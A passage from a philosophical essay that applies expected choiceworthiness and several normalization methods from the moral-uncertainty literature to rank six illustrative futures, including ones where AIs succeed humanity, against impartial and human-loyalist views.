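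Shared world is much harder for valuable succession to overtake. Its expected value is 999*p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which valuable succession exceeds only when *p* is above about 47%. Leaving humans a thousandth of the resources loses only 1 unit out of 1,000 on the impartial view and gains 0.9 on the loyalist view. Because these stakes are nearly equal, the more credible view largely determines which world ranks higher. Even above 47%, the lead is tiny. At 60% credence in the impartial view, valuable succession is worth 600 and shared world 599.8.

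The near-equality depends on how efficient AIs are. If they produced a million times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and humans still held a thousandth of those resources, the human share would reduce total value by about 1,000 units on the impartial view. Valuable succession would then overtake shared world at about 0.09% credence in the impartial view. If the human share shrank to a millionth, the threshold would return to about 47%, assuming the loyalist still valued the world at 0.9.

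### What happens as populations grow

Similarly low thresholds arise in other cases. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study expected moral value, their term for MEC applied to the goodness of outcomes. They compare the total view with several rivals, including the average view, variable-value views and person-affecting views. On variable-value views, each extra person adds less value than the last. On person-affecting views, the only people who count are those who already exist, or those who will exist whatever we do.

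Suppose we could add one person with a good life to a population whose average welfare is higher than that person's. On the total view, the addition is worth the same however many people already exist. On the average view, it makes things worse, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because one more person barely changes the average. So for any credence in the total view above zero, adding the person has higher expected choiceworthiness than not adding them if the population is large enough.

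When the choice concerns extinction or the settlement of other planets, the total view prevails because the value at stake on it grows without limit as the number of possible future people rises, while the value at stake on opposing views is limited. Greaves and Ord estimate how much credence the total view needs to prevail, using a unit on which the total and person-affecting views agree about the value of helping people who already exist. They assume that humanity would last another million years with 7 billion people per century, and that the present generation could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. Reducing the risk is then better overall if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view. For a project that would settle 100,000 planets, the required credence falls to about 1 in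 100 million.

Strictly speaking, the view that prevails may be a critical-level view, on which a new life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some fixed level. The total view sets this level at zero. Under MEC, credence split among several such views has the same effect as credence in one view with their credence-weighted average level, so 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with level *L* are equivalent to 50% in a view with level *L*/5. This hardly affects valuable succession, whose inhabitants have well-being far above any plausible critical level. It would matter if the same total well-being were divided among many more AIs, each with very little. Suppose each human's resources supported 100,000 AIs with a well-being of 0.01 each, where a human has 1. Their total well-being would still be 1,000, but with a critical level of 0.05, each AI would contribute −0.04,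 for a total value of −4,000.

Greaves and Ord do not consider the loyalist view, but we can apply their test to it. To avoid being overpowered, a view must oppose the total view by an amount that grows without limit as the population grows. The loyalist view in the table fails this test because the humans-only world is worth 1 more than valuable succession however many happy AIs there are. A loyalist who valued every additional human life equally would do better, because her stake would grow along with the impartial one if more resources became available. But it would not grow if AIs became more efficient.

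### Is the result fanatical?

Critics call a method fanatical when it lets a view that someone almost certainly rejects settle a question because the stakes are so high according to that view. MacAskill and colleagues quote an example by Brian Hedden, in which we could raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but would halve average happiness. If a unit of total well-being is worth the same as a unit of average well-being, MEC favours doing this unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a result Hedden calls crazy.

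MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but it would have been absurd to conclude that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. Likewise, if more is at stake on one moral view than on another, the calculation should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues admit that tiny probabilities of enormous value cause problems, but they point out that ordinary decision theory has the same problems.

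Greaves and Ord try to separate reasonable cases of acting on a small probability from absurd ones. Insuring a house is sensible even if the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. It is absurd to hand your wallet to an unarmed mugger because he promises you any amount of utility in return, although the expected value might seem to favour it. Greaves and Ord place their results about extinction and space settlement closer to insurance, because an honest inquirer's credence in total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1%, and because the recommendations overturn only mild preferences to the contrary.

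The point about credence also applies to valuable succession, since a credence of 1% is ten times the threshold for ranking it above the humans-only world. The point about mild preferences does not apply, because a loyalist most wants to avoid the end of humanity, and many people who have never thought about population ethics would agree with her.

A person with 95% credence in the loyalist view can reasonably object when MEC gives valuable succession an expected value of 50 and the humans-only world 1. But a 5% chance is not tiny, and the result comes mostly from the assumption that preferring the wrong world loses 999 units if the impartial view is true and only 1 if the loyalist view is. If AIs were a million times as efficient as humans, a credence of one in a million would be enough to put valuable succession ahead, and the comparison with the mugger seems fair in that case. Greaves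 and Ord think it would be reasonable to modify expected value theory for such extreme cases and keep it for the rest. They also accept that someone might reject the whole approach because of results like theirs, though that person would need another method.

### How the unit decides the ranking

Multiplying all the loyalist values by a positive number *a* does not change the loyalist view, which has only an interval scale, but it changes the expected values. If the impartial values stay fixed, valuable succession beats the humans-only world when 999*p* > *a*(1 − *p*), or equivalently when *p* > *a*/(*a* + 999). The table gives the credence in the impartial view above which valuable succession beats each of the three worlds with humans.

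| *a* | Modest human survival | Humans only | Shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 4% | 9% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Using the previous section's values unchanged, with 100 for the best world on each view, means setting *a* at 1,000. A person with equal credence in the two views could rank valuable succession anywhere from first to fourth, depending on *a*. It cannot rank below fourth if she has any credence in the impartial view, because empty succession and suffering succession are worse on that view and no better on the other.

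A rough value for *a* is often enough. Someone with 20% credence in the impartial view only needs to decide whether *a* is above or below 250 to rank valuable succession against the humans-only world. MacAskill and colleagues use a rough range when they discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give much of their income to the global poor. They ask how small a chance of saving a drowning child would still make it wrong to keep $3,200. One in ten seems enough to them, but they are much less sure about one in a hundred. They infer that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times, but perhaps less than a hundred times, the stakes if he is wrong.

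### Shared judgements

Setting *a* at 1 assumed that the two views agree on how much better the humans-only world is than an empty one. Such comparisons are convincing when two views differ on only one point. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans (the narrow view) with one that counts all sentient creatures (the wide view). A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both. If 800 animals are added, each worth half as much as a human on the wide view, the world is still worth 100 on the narrow view but 500 on the wide one. It would be strange to say that humans matter less on the wide view just because animals matter too.

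If the loyalist view were simply utilitarianism for humans, *a* = 1 would be the natural choice. But the two views also disagree about how human worlds compare. Modest human survival is worth 40% as much as the humans-only world on the loyalist view, but only a billionth as much on the impartial view, supposing that humans confined to Earth would have a billionth of the well-being. If *a* were chosen so that the views agreed about the value of modest human survival rather than the humans-only world, it would be 0.0000000025, and almost any credence in the impartial view would put valuable succession above both human worlds.

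MacAskill and colleagues make the same criticism of an account suggested by Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli. They compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian view that takes the square root of each person's years of life. Saving a 16-year-old who would then live nine more years is worth 9 on the first view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second. If she is 64, saving her is worth 9 on the first view and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the second. Each case seems to supply a judgement that both views share, but the exchange rate is 9 to 1 for the 16-year-old and about 17 to 1 for the 64-year-old.

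A mixed view can provide a better comparison. Abel, in another of their examples, is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only achievement does, or both do, but he is sure how he would weigh them if both did. He can use those weights to compare the view that only pleasure counts with the view that only achievement does. Someone unsure about valuable succession could likewise imagine that total well-being and humanity's flourishing both matter, and ask how much AI well-being would make up for the loss of humanity. On this mixed view, the humans-only world is worth 1 for its well-being and *a* for humanity's flourishing, so AIs would make up for the loss if they had (*a* + 1) times as much well-being as the humans.

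With *a* = 1, they would need only twice as much. A person who would accept that exchange is hardly loyal to humanity, so the unit behind the 0.1% threshold probably understates what is at stake for a loyalist. With *a* = 999, they would need a thousand times as much, which is exactly the amount valuable succession contains. I don't trust anyone's intuition to distinguish a hundredfold gain from a thousandfold one, but the question at least gives *a* a meaning people can think about. The question has no answer for someone like Beth, who is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered, and no value of *a* is correct if well-being and loyalty are incomparable in the same way.

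### Amplified theories

One moral theory is an amplified version of another if both rank options in the same order and give the same ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, but every difference is larger on the first. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who values the welfare of her family and friends more than that of strangers, then comes to believe that everyone's welfare has equal value. She might conclude that her relationships never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might conclude that she has the same valuable relationship with everybody, so strangers matter more than she thought. They call these views Benthamite utilitarianism and kinship utilitarianism. Sophie would make the same choices if she were certain of either one, but more is at stake on the kinship version.

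A loyalist who starts to take the impartial view seriously faces the same choice. She might suspect that belonging to humanity adds nothing to the value of a life, as Shiller's comparison of species loyalty with other biases suggests. In that case, human flourishing matters less on the impartial view than on her old one, and *a* is above 1. Or she might come to see the AIs as family. Human flourishing then matters as much as it did before, AI flourishing matters equally, and *a* is 1. So her reason for doubting loyalty affects how much weight the impartial view should get.

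Critics might reply that two theories with the same ranking and ratios are the same theory. MacAskill and colleagues answer with an analogy to mass. It seems possible for everything in one universe to have twice the mass of its counterpart in another, even though the mass ratios within each universe are the same. If choiceworthiness is also a real property that comes in amounts, theories can differ about how much of it options have. Claims about *a* would then be meaningful, but we would still need a way to decide which one to believe. For that, they recommend the ordinary methods of ethics, along with a preference for changing one's beliefs as little as new arguments require.

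Someone unsure about *a* can spread her credence over several values, but the result depends on which view's unit she holds fixed. Suppose she is 90% confident that *a* is 1 and 10% confident that it is 10,000. If she holds the impartial unit fixed and lets the size of the loyalist stakes vary, the average of *a* is about 1,001, and the threshold for ranking valuable succession above humans only is 50%. If she holds the loyalist unit fixed, the impartial stakes are either full size or a ten-thousandth of that, so they average 90% of full size and the threshold is 0.11%. The first case fits a utilitarian who wonders how strong loyalty might be, while the second fits a loyalist who is unsure whether to see AIs as family, because she starts from a settled sense of what humanity is worth.

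### Whose unit is it?

Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the source of a person's doubt determines whether she can justify a common unit. One of his characters is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the theories of two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each had published an exact value function, he would have no reason to think the two functions used the same unit. Another character, Inti, is torn between her own intuitions. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible and assigns 1 to eating the fish and −1 to avoiding it. She then supposes, keeping the same unit, that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because her frustrated craving is as bad as before, but eating it is now −6. With equal credence in the two suppositions, eating has an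 expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish.

By this standard, a reader has no grounds for any value of *a* if she is unsure about valuable succession because Shiller and Williams both seem wise. If she is drawn to both views herself, she can do what Inti does. But Aboodi claims only that some such cases are justified, and a thousandfold difference in well-being is harder to imagine than a plate of fish.

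Makins would drop the theories' own numbers and have a person ask how much she would desire each option if a given view were true. Her answers are all on the scale of her own desires, so the views have a common unit. This method also limits swamping, because her desires need not grow in proportion to well-being. If she would want valuable succession just ten times as much as humans only if the impartial view were true, and her desire for humans only were the same whichever view were true, the threshold between those two worlds would rise from 0.1% to 10%. But Makins intends these desires to reflect a compromise between morality and other concerns, including self-interest. That makes sense for a lottery winner deciding what to do with her money. It is less suitable for a moral ranking of worlds, since a defender of the impartial view would say that someone who wants valuable succession just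 ten times as much has misjudged how good it is.

### Constructivism about comparisons

Most of these proposals look for a comparison between theories first and then use it to work out the ranking. Constructivism, which Ross suggested and Stefan Riedener has defended, instead derives facts about how two theories compare from facts about how it is reasonable to choose when unsure between them. Greaves and Ord discuss a subjective form, on which everyone must settle on some standard of comparison but many standards are permissible. They credit Riedener with a theorem about uncertainty over value that resembles the classic results of expected utility theory. Those results show that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can describe her as maximizing expected value on some scale.

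For example, suppose that someone has 10% credence in the impartial view and, after reflection, ranks valuable succession and humans only equally. This implies that her *a* is 111, which settles the other comparisons. Shared world has an expected value of about 190, valuable succession and humans only have 100 each, and modest human survival has 40. If these results seem wrong to her, she has to revise her initial judgement.

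MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. They describe Kate, who has 20% credence in Singer's view of our duties to the poor and 80% in common-sense morality. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but we think so because we can already see that more is at stake if Singer is right. The objection works well in Kate's case but has less force for the six worlds, where there may be no prior comparison to discover. Constructivism has a more practical drawback there, since it can make a person's rankings consistent but gives no starting judgement to someone who turned to MEC because she had no idea how to rank valuable succession.

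### If loyalty has absolute priority

A loyalist might deny that any amount of AI well-being could make up for the end of humanity. As *a* grows without limit, *a*/(*a* + 999) approaches 100%, so any nonzero credence in such a view would put valuable succession below the humans-only world. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this problem with Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. MEC forbids the lie, which seems absurd.

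MEC fails even if we accept the absurd result, because Doug should also have some tiny credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Both of his options then have some chance of being infinitely bad, and MEC can't rank them. Similarly, a tiny credence in an absolute duty to bring about the happiest possible beings would cancel the absolute loyalist's advantage and leave the expected value of the humans-only world undefined.

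We can avoid infinities by giving each world two scores and using the second only to break ties in the first. On the absolute loyalist view, humanity's flourishing belongs in the first score and everything else in the second. If the impartial view also puts well-being in the second score, loyalty always wins. But a version of the impartial view could put well-being in the first score, with the humans-only world at 1 as before. Valuable succession then beats the humans-only world only if credence in this version is more than a 999th of the credence in absolute loyalism. For someone with 50% credence in absolute loyalism, about 0.05% is enough. So even if loyalism gives humanity absolute priority, we still have to decide how to compare it with the impartial view. MacAskill and colleagues make this move for Doug, although they find it more natural to put well-being in the second score. They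 also suggest treating absolutist views as merely ordinal, in which case MEC would not apply to those views.

Which world ranks first depends on what has priority. If humanity's flourishing has priority and impartial well-being only breaks ties, the order is humans only, shared world, modest human survival and then valuable succession. If the priority is only that humans survive, the three worlds with humans tie, and well-being breaks the tie in favor of shared world. Valuable succession is still fourth.

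### Côté's impossibility results

All these calculations assume that expected choiceworthiness exists, which Côté (2023) disputes in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He claims to show that the concept is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also concludes, more generally, that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must generate pathological results, so if he is right, abandoning MEC for a rival method would not solve the problem.

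The six-worlds example avoids an undefined sum by stipulating only two views, each with finite values. One could object that a real person should have some credence in many other moral theories, so she isn't entitled to such a short list. MacAskill and colleagues define MEC so that it applies only when we can determine the options' expected choiceworthiness. This keeps the rule consistent where the sum is undefined, but the rule then gives no ranking in those cases. If Côté is right about the general case, expected values for valuable succession are at best results of a simplified model, and anyone who uses them has to explain why it is acceptable to omit the other theories.

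## Variance normalization and other ways to give views equal influence

A person who finds no common unit for the impartial and loyalist views can still put them on one scale with variance normalization. This method rescales the values each view assigns so that they are equally spread out, and the person then maximizes expected choiceworthiness as before. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Economists face the same problem with interpersonal comparisons, when they try to add up different people's preferences, which also lack a common unit.

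### The procedure

For the six worlds, the method takes four steps.

1. List the worlds and decide how much weight each gets. Here all six get the same.
2. Find each view's standard deviation over the list, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean.
3. Divide each view's values by that view's standard deviation.
4. Average the results for each world, weighted by credence.

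If *p* is the credence in the impartial view, *I* and *L* are the impartial and loyalist values, and *σ* is a standard deviation, the score of a world *A* is:

Score(*A*) = *p* × *I*(*A*)/*σ*(*I*) + (1 − *p*) × *L*(*A*)/*σ*(*L*)

The original impartial values run from −100 to 100, with a mean of 16.7, a variance of about 4,719 and a standard deviation of about 68.7. The loyalist values run from 0 to 100, with a mean of 38.3, a variance of about 1,814 and a standard deviation of about 42.6. The table shows each view's values divided by its standard deviation, and the scores for someone with equal credence in the two views. As before, the figures for the six worlds are illustrative, and neither they nor the thresholds below come from the works discussed.

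| World | Impartial view | Loyalist view | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 1.45 | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| Humans only | 0.001 | 2.35 | 1.17 |
| Valuable succession | 1.46 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Modest human survival | Just above 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Empty succession | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering succession | −1.46 | 0 | −0.73 |

Also subtracting each view's mean would turn the values into z-scores. This would shift all six worlds by the same amount, so it would not change their order.

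Valuable succession ranks fourth when credence in the impartial view is below 39%. It rises to third at 39%, where it passes modest human survival, to second at 62%, where it passes humans only, and to first at 99.93%, where it passes shared world. Humans only ranks first when credence is below about 14%, and shared world ranks first between about 14% and 99.93%.

These thresholds are far higher than those from assuming the two views agree on the value of humans only. Variance normalization sets the previous section's multiplier *a* at about 1,613. It also makes the ranking much less sensitive to how efficient AIs are. If AIs produced a million times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, instead of a thousand, the threshold against humans only would still be 62%. At ten times, it would be 64%. Greater efficiency raises the impartial view's stakes, but it also raises the standard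 deviation they are divided by, which cancels the increase.

### Why give views equal say?

Equal spread is meant to satisfy what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the principle of equal say, which holds that two views with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over a person's decisions. Their main example is a person unsure between average and total utilitarianism, who needs a common unit to compare them. Two ways of setting that unit both seem partisan. If she makes the theories agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, total utilitarianism will outweigh average utilitarianism in almost every real choice about population. If she makes them agree about worlds with 10<sup>100</sup> people, average utilitarianism will decide almost everything.

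The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people, and nobody can be unfair to a theory. If little is at stake in a choice according to a theory, the calculation should reflect that.

MacAskill and colleagues agree with him wherever a real comparison between theories exists. They return to the narrow utilitarianism that counts only humans and the wide one that counts all sentient creatures. If we rescale both theories so that the best world in the example, with 100 humans and 800 animals, scores 100 on each, the 100 humans alone are worth 100 on the narrow theory but only 20 on the wide one. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought.

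The same thing happens with valuable succession, on a larger scale. In the table above, the humans-only outcome is worth about 1,600 times as much on the loyalist view as on the impartial view. A loyalist who came to think AI well-being counts equally would hardly conclude that human flourishing had lost more than 99.9% of its value.

In another of their examples, Meursault's reading leads him from common-sense ethics to nihilism. He decides that art has no value, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that his own happiness is worth nothing. A method that always equalizes the spread implies that each loss makes whatever remains more important, so his own happiness reaches its greatest value just before he stops valuing it. Yet it would be natural for him to think that less is at stake after each loss.

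MacAskill and colleagues therefore keep variance normalization for theories that have no common unit. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on the loyalist view or the impartial one, giving them equal influence doesn't misrepresent the stakes. The method suits someone like Beth, from the previous section, who thinks the values she is torn between could never be weighed against each other. It suits Abel less well, since he already knows how he would weigh them.

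Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow a person to rescale two theories deliberately, even if they are comparable, to stop an improbable theory with enormous stakes from settling every question. Their example is a near-absolute ban on lying, which works much like the absolute ban in Doug's case. With the natural common unit, a tiny credence in the ban rules out almost every lie, even one that would save billions of people. A loyalist who is 95% confident but finds valuable succession ranked far above humans only might want to rescale for the same reason. But she would then be using the method to correct expected choiceworthiness, and would need to explain why high stakes should count for less.

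### Two arguments for variance

Giving views equal say could mean equalizing their range, their variance or something else. Sepielli and the economist Amartya Sen have suggested that any choice between such measures is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments that the choice isn't arbitrary.

One argument for variance normalization starts with uniform views, which give every option the same value. A uniform view has no influence on what to choose, whatever its credence, so we can measure another view's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform view. With two options, each view is a point on a graph whose coordinates are the values of the options, and the uniform views form a diagonal line. A view that assigns −4 and 1 is farther from the diagonal than one that assigns 3 and 4, because its values are further apart. With six worlds, each view is a point in six dimensions.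 The nearest uniform view assigns every world the mean of the original view's values, and the straight-line distance to it is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. Making the distances equal across views therefore makes the variances equal.

The argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If we count only the largest difference, equal distance means an equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice. Unlike the other two measures, it treats all directions in the space alike.

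Their other argument comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the outcome if every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides her credence, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one view. The chance that this reverses her choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value between them on that view. A reversal improves the outcome by that same difference, by the view's standards, so the expected improvement is proportional to the square of the difference. Adding the squares for all pairs of options gives a quantity proportional to the variance, so views with equal variance gain equally from a little extra credence.

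Someone who counts only the chance of deciding the outcome would equalize the average difference between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the improvement should count too, since a utilitarian has much less to gain from winning a dispute over a pinprick than one over a million deaths. MacAskill and colleagues also find the voting argument more convincing than the geometrical one. It seems more convincing to me too, because it gives a reason for squaring the differences, whereas the geometrical argument depends on assuming a measure of distance that squares them.

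### Range and extinction-to-best scaling

An older rule, the philosopher Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. For the six worlds, this means dividing the impartial values by their range of 200 and the loyalist values by their range of 100. Valuable succession then passes modest human survival at 44% credence in the impartial view, humans only at 67% and shared world at 99.94%.

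Equal ranges cause trouble because only a theory's two extreme options affect its scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism that caps value at ten billion happy lives and disvalue at ten billion lives of agony. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden, with little difference within each group. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces the problem. A theory that puts most options near either extreme has a large variance relative to its range, so equalizing variance shrinks its scale more.

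The same effect is milder for valuable succession. The loyalist view puts five of the six worlds within ten points of its best or worst value, and its standard deviation is 43% of its range, compared with 34% for the impartial view. The loyalist view therefore has more influence with equal ranges than with equal variances, which raises valuable succession's threshold against humans only by five points.

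Range scaling also favors views that disregard bad outcomes, as a commenter on the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out. The impartial view's range runs from the misery of suffering succession to the joy of valuable succession, so the difference between an empty universe and the best world takes up only half of it. The strict loyalist view ranks nothing below an empty universe, so that difference can take up its whole range.

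Another rule avoids this by leaving bad worlds out. It fixes empty succession at 0 and each view's best world at 1. Since both views already assign 0 and 100 to those worlds, this is the same as averaging the original values. The thresholds fall to 29%, 50% and 99.89%. The threshold against humans only is 50% because each of the two worlds compared is best on one view and worth almost nothing on the other.

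| What the scaling makes equal | Modest human survival | Humans only | Shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 29% | 50% | 99.89% |
| Average deviation from the median | 34% | 57% | 99.91% |
| Variance | 39% | 62% | 99.93% |
| Average difference between pairs | 39% | 62% | 99.93% |
| Range | 44% | 67% | 99.94% |

Each percentage is the credence in the impartial view at which valuable succession begins to rank above that world. The voting argument might support using either variance or the average difference between pairs. Both give the same thresholds to the precision shown, so the dispute over whether to count the size of the improvement makes no practical difference here.

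Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject two further scalings, which equalize the distance from the mean to the best option or from the mean to the worst. Sepielli mentioned the distance to the best option when he called Lockhart's choice arbitrary. Decades earlier, Sen had proposed an equivalent of the distance to the worst option while arguing against using equal ranges to compare different people's preferences. Each scaling gives different weights to two theories that are exact mirror images, such as one on which a few options are extremely good and one on which a few are extremely bad. For the six worlds, the two scalings put the threshold against the humans-only world at 57% and 75%.

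The choice of scaling rule matters most for someone with between 50% and 67% credence in the impartial view, because it can determine whether they rank valuable succession above or below humans only. It hardly affects the comparison between valuable succession and shared world. Replacing shared world with valuable succession loses 90 points on the loyalist view and gains a tenth of a point on the impartial view, and the loss remains much larger than the gain under all these rules.

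### How the list of worlds changes the ranking

Suffering succession is worst or joint worst on both views, so anyone unsure between the two would rank it last or joint last. Yet leaving it off the list can change the order of the other worlds. Without it, the impartial values lose their lowest value and their standard deviation falls from 68.7 to about 48.9, while that of the loyalist values barely changes. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes each impartial point count for more, so valuable succession beats humans only when credence in the impartial view is above 53%, rather than 62%. Someone with 57% credence in that view would therefore rank humans only above valuable succession if suffering succession is on the list, but would reverse the two if it is left off.

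Range scaling is even more sensitive to which worlds are included. Without suffering succession, both views have a range of 100, and the threshold drops from 67% to 50%. Extinction-to-best scaling is unaffected by suffering succession but still depends on which world is best. If the humans-only world were missing, the loyalist's best world would be the shared world, and the threshold against modest human survival would rise from 29% to 31%.

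The value assigned to suffering succession matters as much as whether it is included. Making AI suffering ten times worse, from −100 to −1,000, raises the variance threshold against a humans-only world from 62% to 90%. A person who became convinced that suffering AIs matter more than she had thought would then have to give happy AIs less weight against humanity. That change comes from rescaling a wider range of impartial values to the same spread, not from any moral reason.

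In social choice theory, a method violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives when adding or removing one option reverses the order of two others. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, reports that every scaling it considers has this defect. It still argues that range scaling is better than its reputation. Adding an exact copy of an existing option changes the variance but not the range. If the list contained two nearly identical versions of suffering succession, the threshold against humans only would rise from 62% to 64% with equal variances and stay at 67% with equal ranges.

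Copies can appear in less obvious ways. The post gives the example of a choice made after a trivial discovery, such as whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. The colour doesn't matter on any moral view, but a plan can now specify one act for red and another for blue. Many of the possible plans will mix good acts with bad ones, which narrows the spread of the plans' expected values. If the discovery bears on choices that matter more on one view than on another, the views' relative influence changes. The post describes this as a serious worry because it prevents us from dividing the universe into relevant and irrelevant facts and ignoring the irrelevant ones.

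MacAskill and colleagues address the problem of copies by giving each option a size, which they call a measure, and weighting the option by its size when calculating the variance. The sizes add up to 1. If suffering succession is split into two versions, each gets a twelfth of the total instead of the original sixth, and the threshold stays at 62%. Giving the options equal weights in the procedure above was already a choice of measure.

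### Normalizing over all possible options

A measure prevents copies from changing the result, but it doesn't determine which worlds belong on the list. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose a broad version of the method, which calculates the scale once by averaging the variance over all the sets of options a person could face, weighted by how likely each set is. The same scale then applies to every decision, so dropping suffering succession from one comparison doesn't change it. The narrow version, used in the example with six worlds, calculates a new scale for each decision.

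They give two reasons for preferring the broad version. The first is that the narrow one can produce cycles. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a view that ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, 30% in a view that ranks them A, C, B, and 30% in a view that ranks them B, A, C. If she faces only two options at a time, equalizing the spread leaves only each view's preference between them, so she follows the majority of her credence. She chooses B over A with 70% of her credence, C over B with 70%, and A over C with 60%. A person who considers only the impartial and loyalist views can't end up in such a cycle by comparing worlds in pairs, because she always follows the more probable view.

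The other reason applies fully to valuable succession. Some choices have higher stakes on one view than on another, and a narrow method removes this difference. If the list contained only valuable succession and shared world, the narrow method would give the impartial view's tenth of a point the same weight as the loyalist view's 90 points. The threshold for preferring valuable succession would fall from 99.93% to 50% confidence in the impartial view. Anyone slightly more confident in the impartial view than in the loyalist view would then give up humanity's flourishing for a tenth of a percent more well-being.

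To average over every set of options she might face, a person needs to know how likely each set is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these probabilities from her fundamental prior, the credences she would have before any evidence. Her current credences change as she learns and makes decisions, so if they were used, the scale would change too. She could then choose an option knowing that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had taken another. Some philosophers of probability think a fundamental prior is just a fact about a person's psychology. Others think reason limits what it can be, perhaps to a single prior.

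The threshold depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the six worlds are the only possible ones. If humans only and modest human survival have 48% of the weight each and the other four worlds have 1% each, the threshold against humans only is about 35%. If the three worlds without humans share 97% equally and the three with humans have 1% each, the threshold is about 85%. Worlds full of AIs have little weight on the first prior, so little is usually at stake on the impartial view, and the method magnifies the few cases where much is. On the second prior, most of the weight is on worlds without humans, which score 0 on the loyalist view, so the method magnifies loyalist stakes instead.

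Nobody knows their own fundamental prior over possible futures in this much detail, and the broad version needs one over every possible choice, including trivial ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their method is hard to use, but say they are offering a standard for correct action under uncertainty, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow. Although MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote the paper that argues for the broad version, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow one. They argue that it is easier to apply and doesn't misrepresent the stakes if the theories have no common unit. They also say that someone who finds reversals like the one at 57% compelling could reasonably choose the broad version.

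The broad version seems better in principle for ranking futures. Someone picked the six worlds as points of comparison for a discussion, and the order of two of them shouldn't depend on which others she happened to include. But the broad version gives no threshold until she settles on a prior, so the 62% figure holds only for this list with these weights.

### Forethought's comparison of three methods

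An example in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how much a choice can depend on the scaling. It divides credence equally among three utilitarian views: one on which value has no limit in either direction, one on which it has both an upper and a lower limit, and one on which good outcomes have an upper limit but bad ones can get worse indefinitely. The choice is between a safety-focused option with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, which resembles our society without its worst flaws, and an upside-focused option with a 70% chance of a near-best future.

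| Outcome | Value if unbounded | Value if bounded both ways | Value if bounded above only | Chance with safety focus | Chance with upside focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

The first method, extinction-to-best scaling, uses the values as they stand. It strongly favours safety and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. If a near-best future is treated as the best feasible one, the values in the table average about 0.53 for safety and −333 for upside. Almost all of the −333 comes from the view without a lower limit, on which a 10% chance of the worst future subtracts 1,000 points.

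Variance normalization makes the two options about equally attractive, with safety narrowly ahead in Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation. That result depends on their assumptions about how likely different outcomes are. Giving the four outcomes in the table equal weight would put the upside-focused option ahead, by about 0.46 to 0.35.

The third method compares the views in pairs, using judgements they share. The unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above both count each additional bad thing as equally bad, so it is natural to suppose they agree on how bad the worst future is. Scaling the unbounded view to match multiplies its values by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their values stay the same. With the values in the table, the upside-focused option then looks far more attractive, at about 1,667 against 167.

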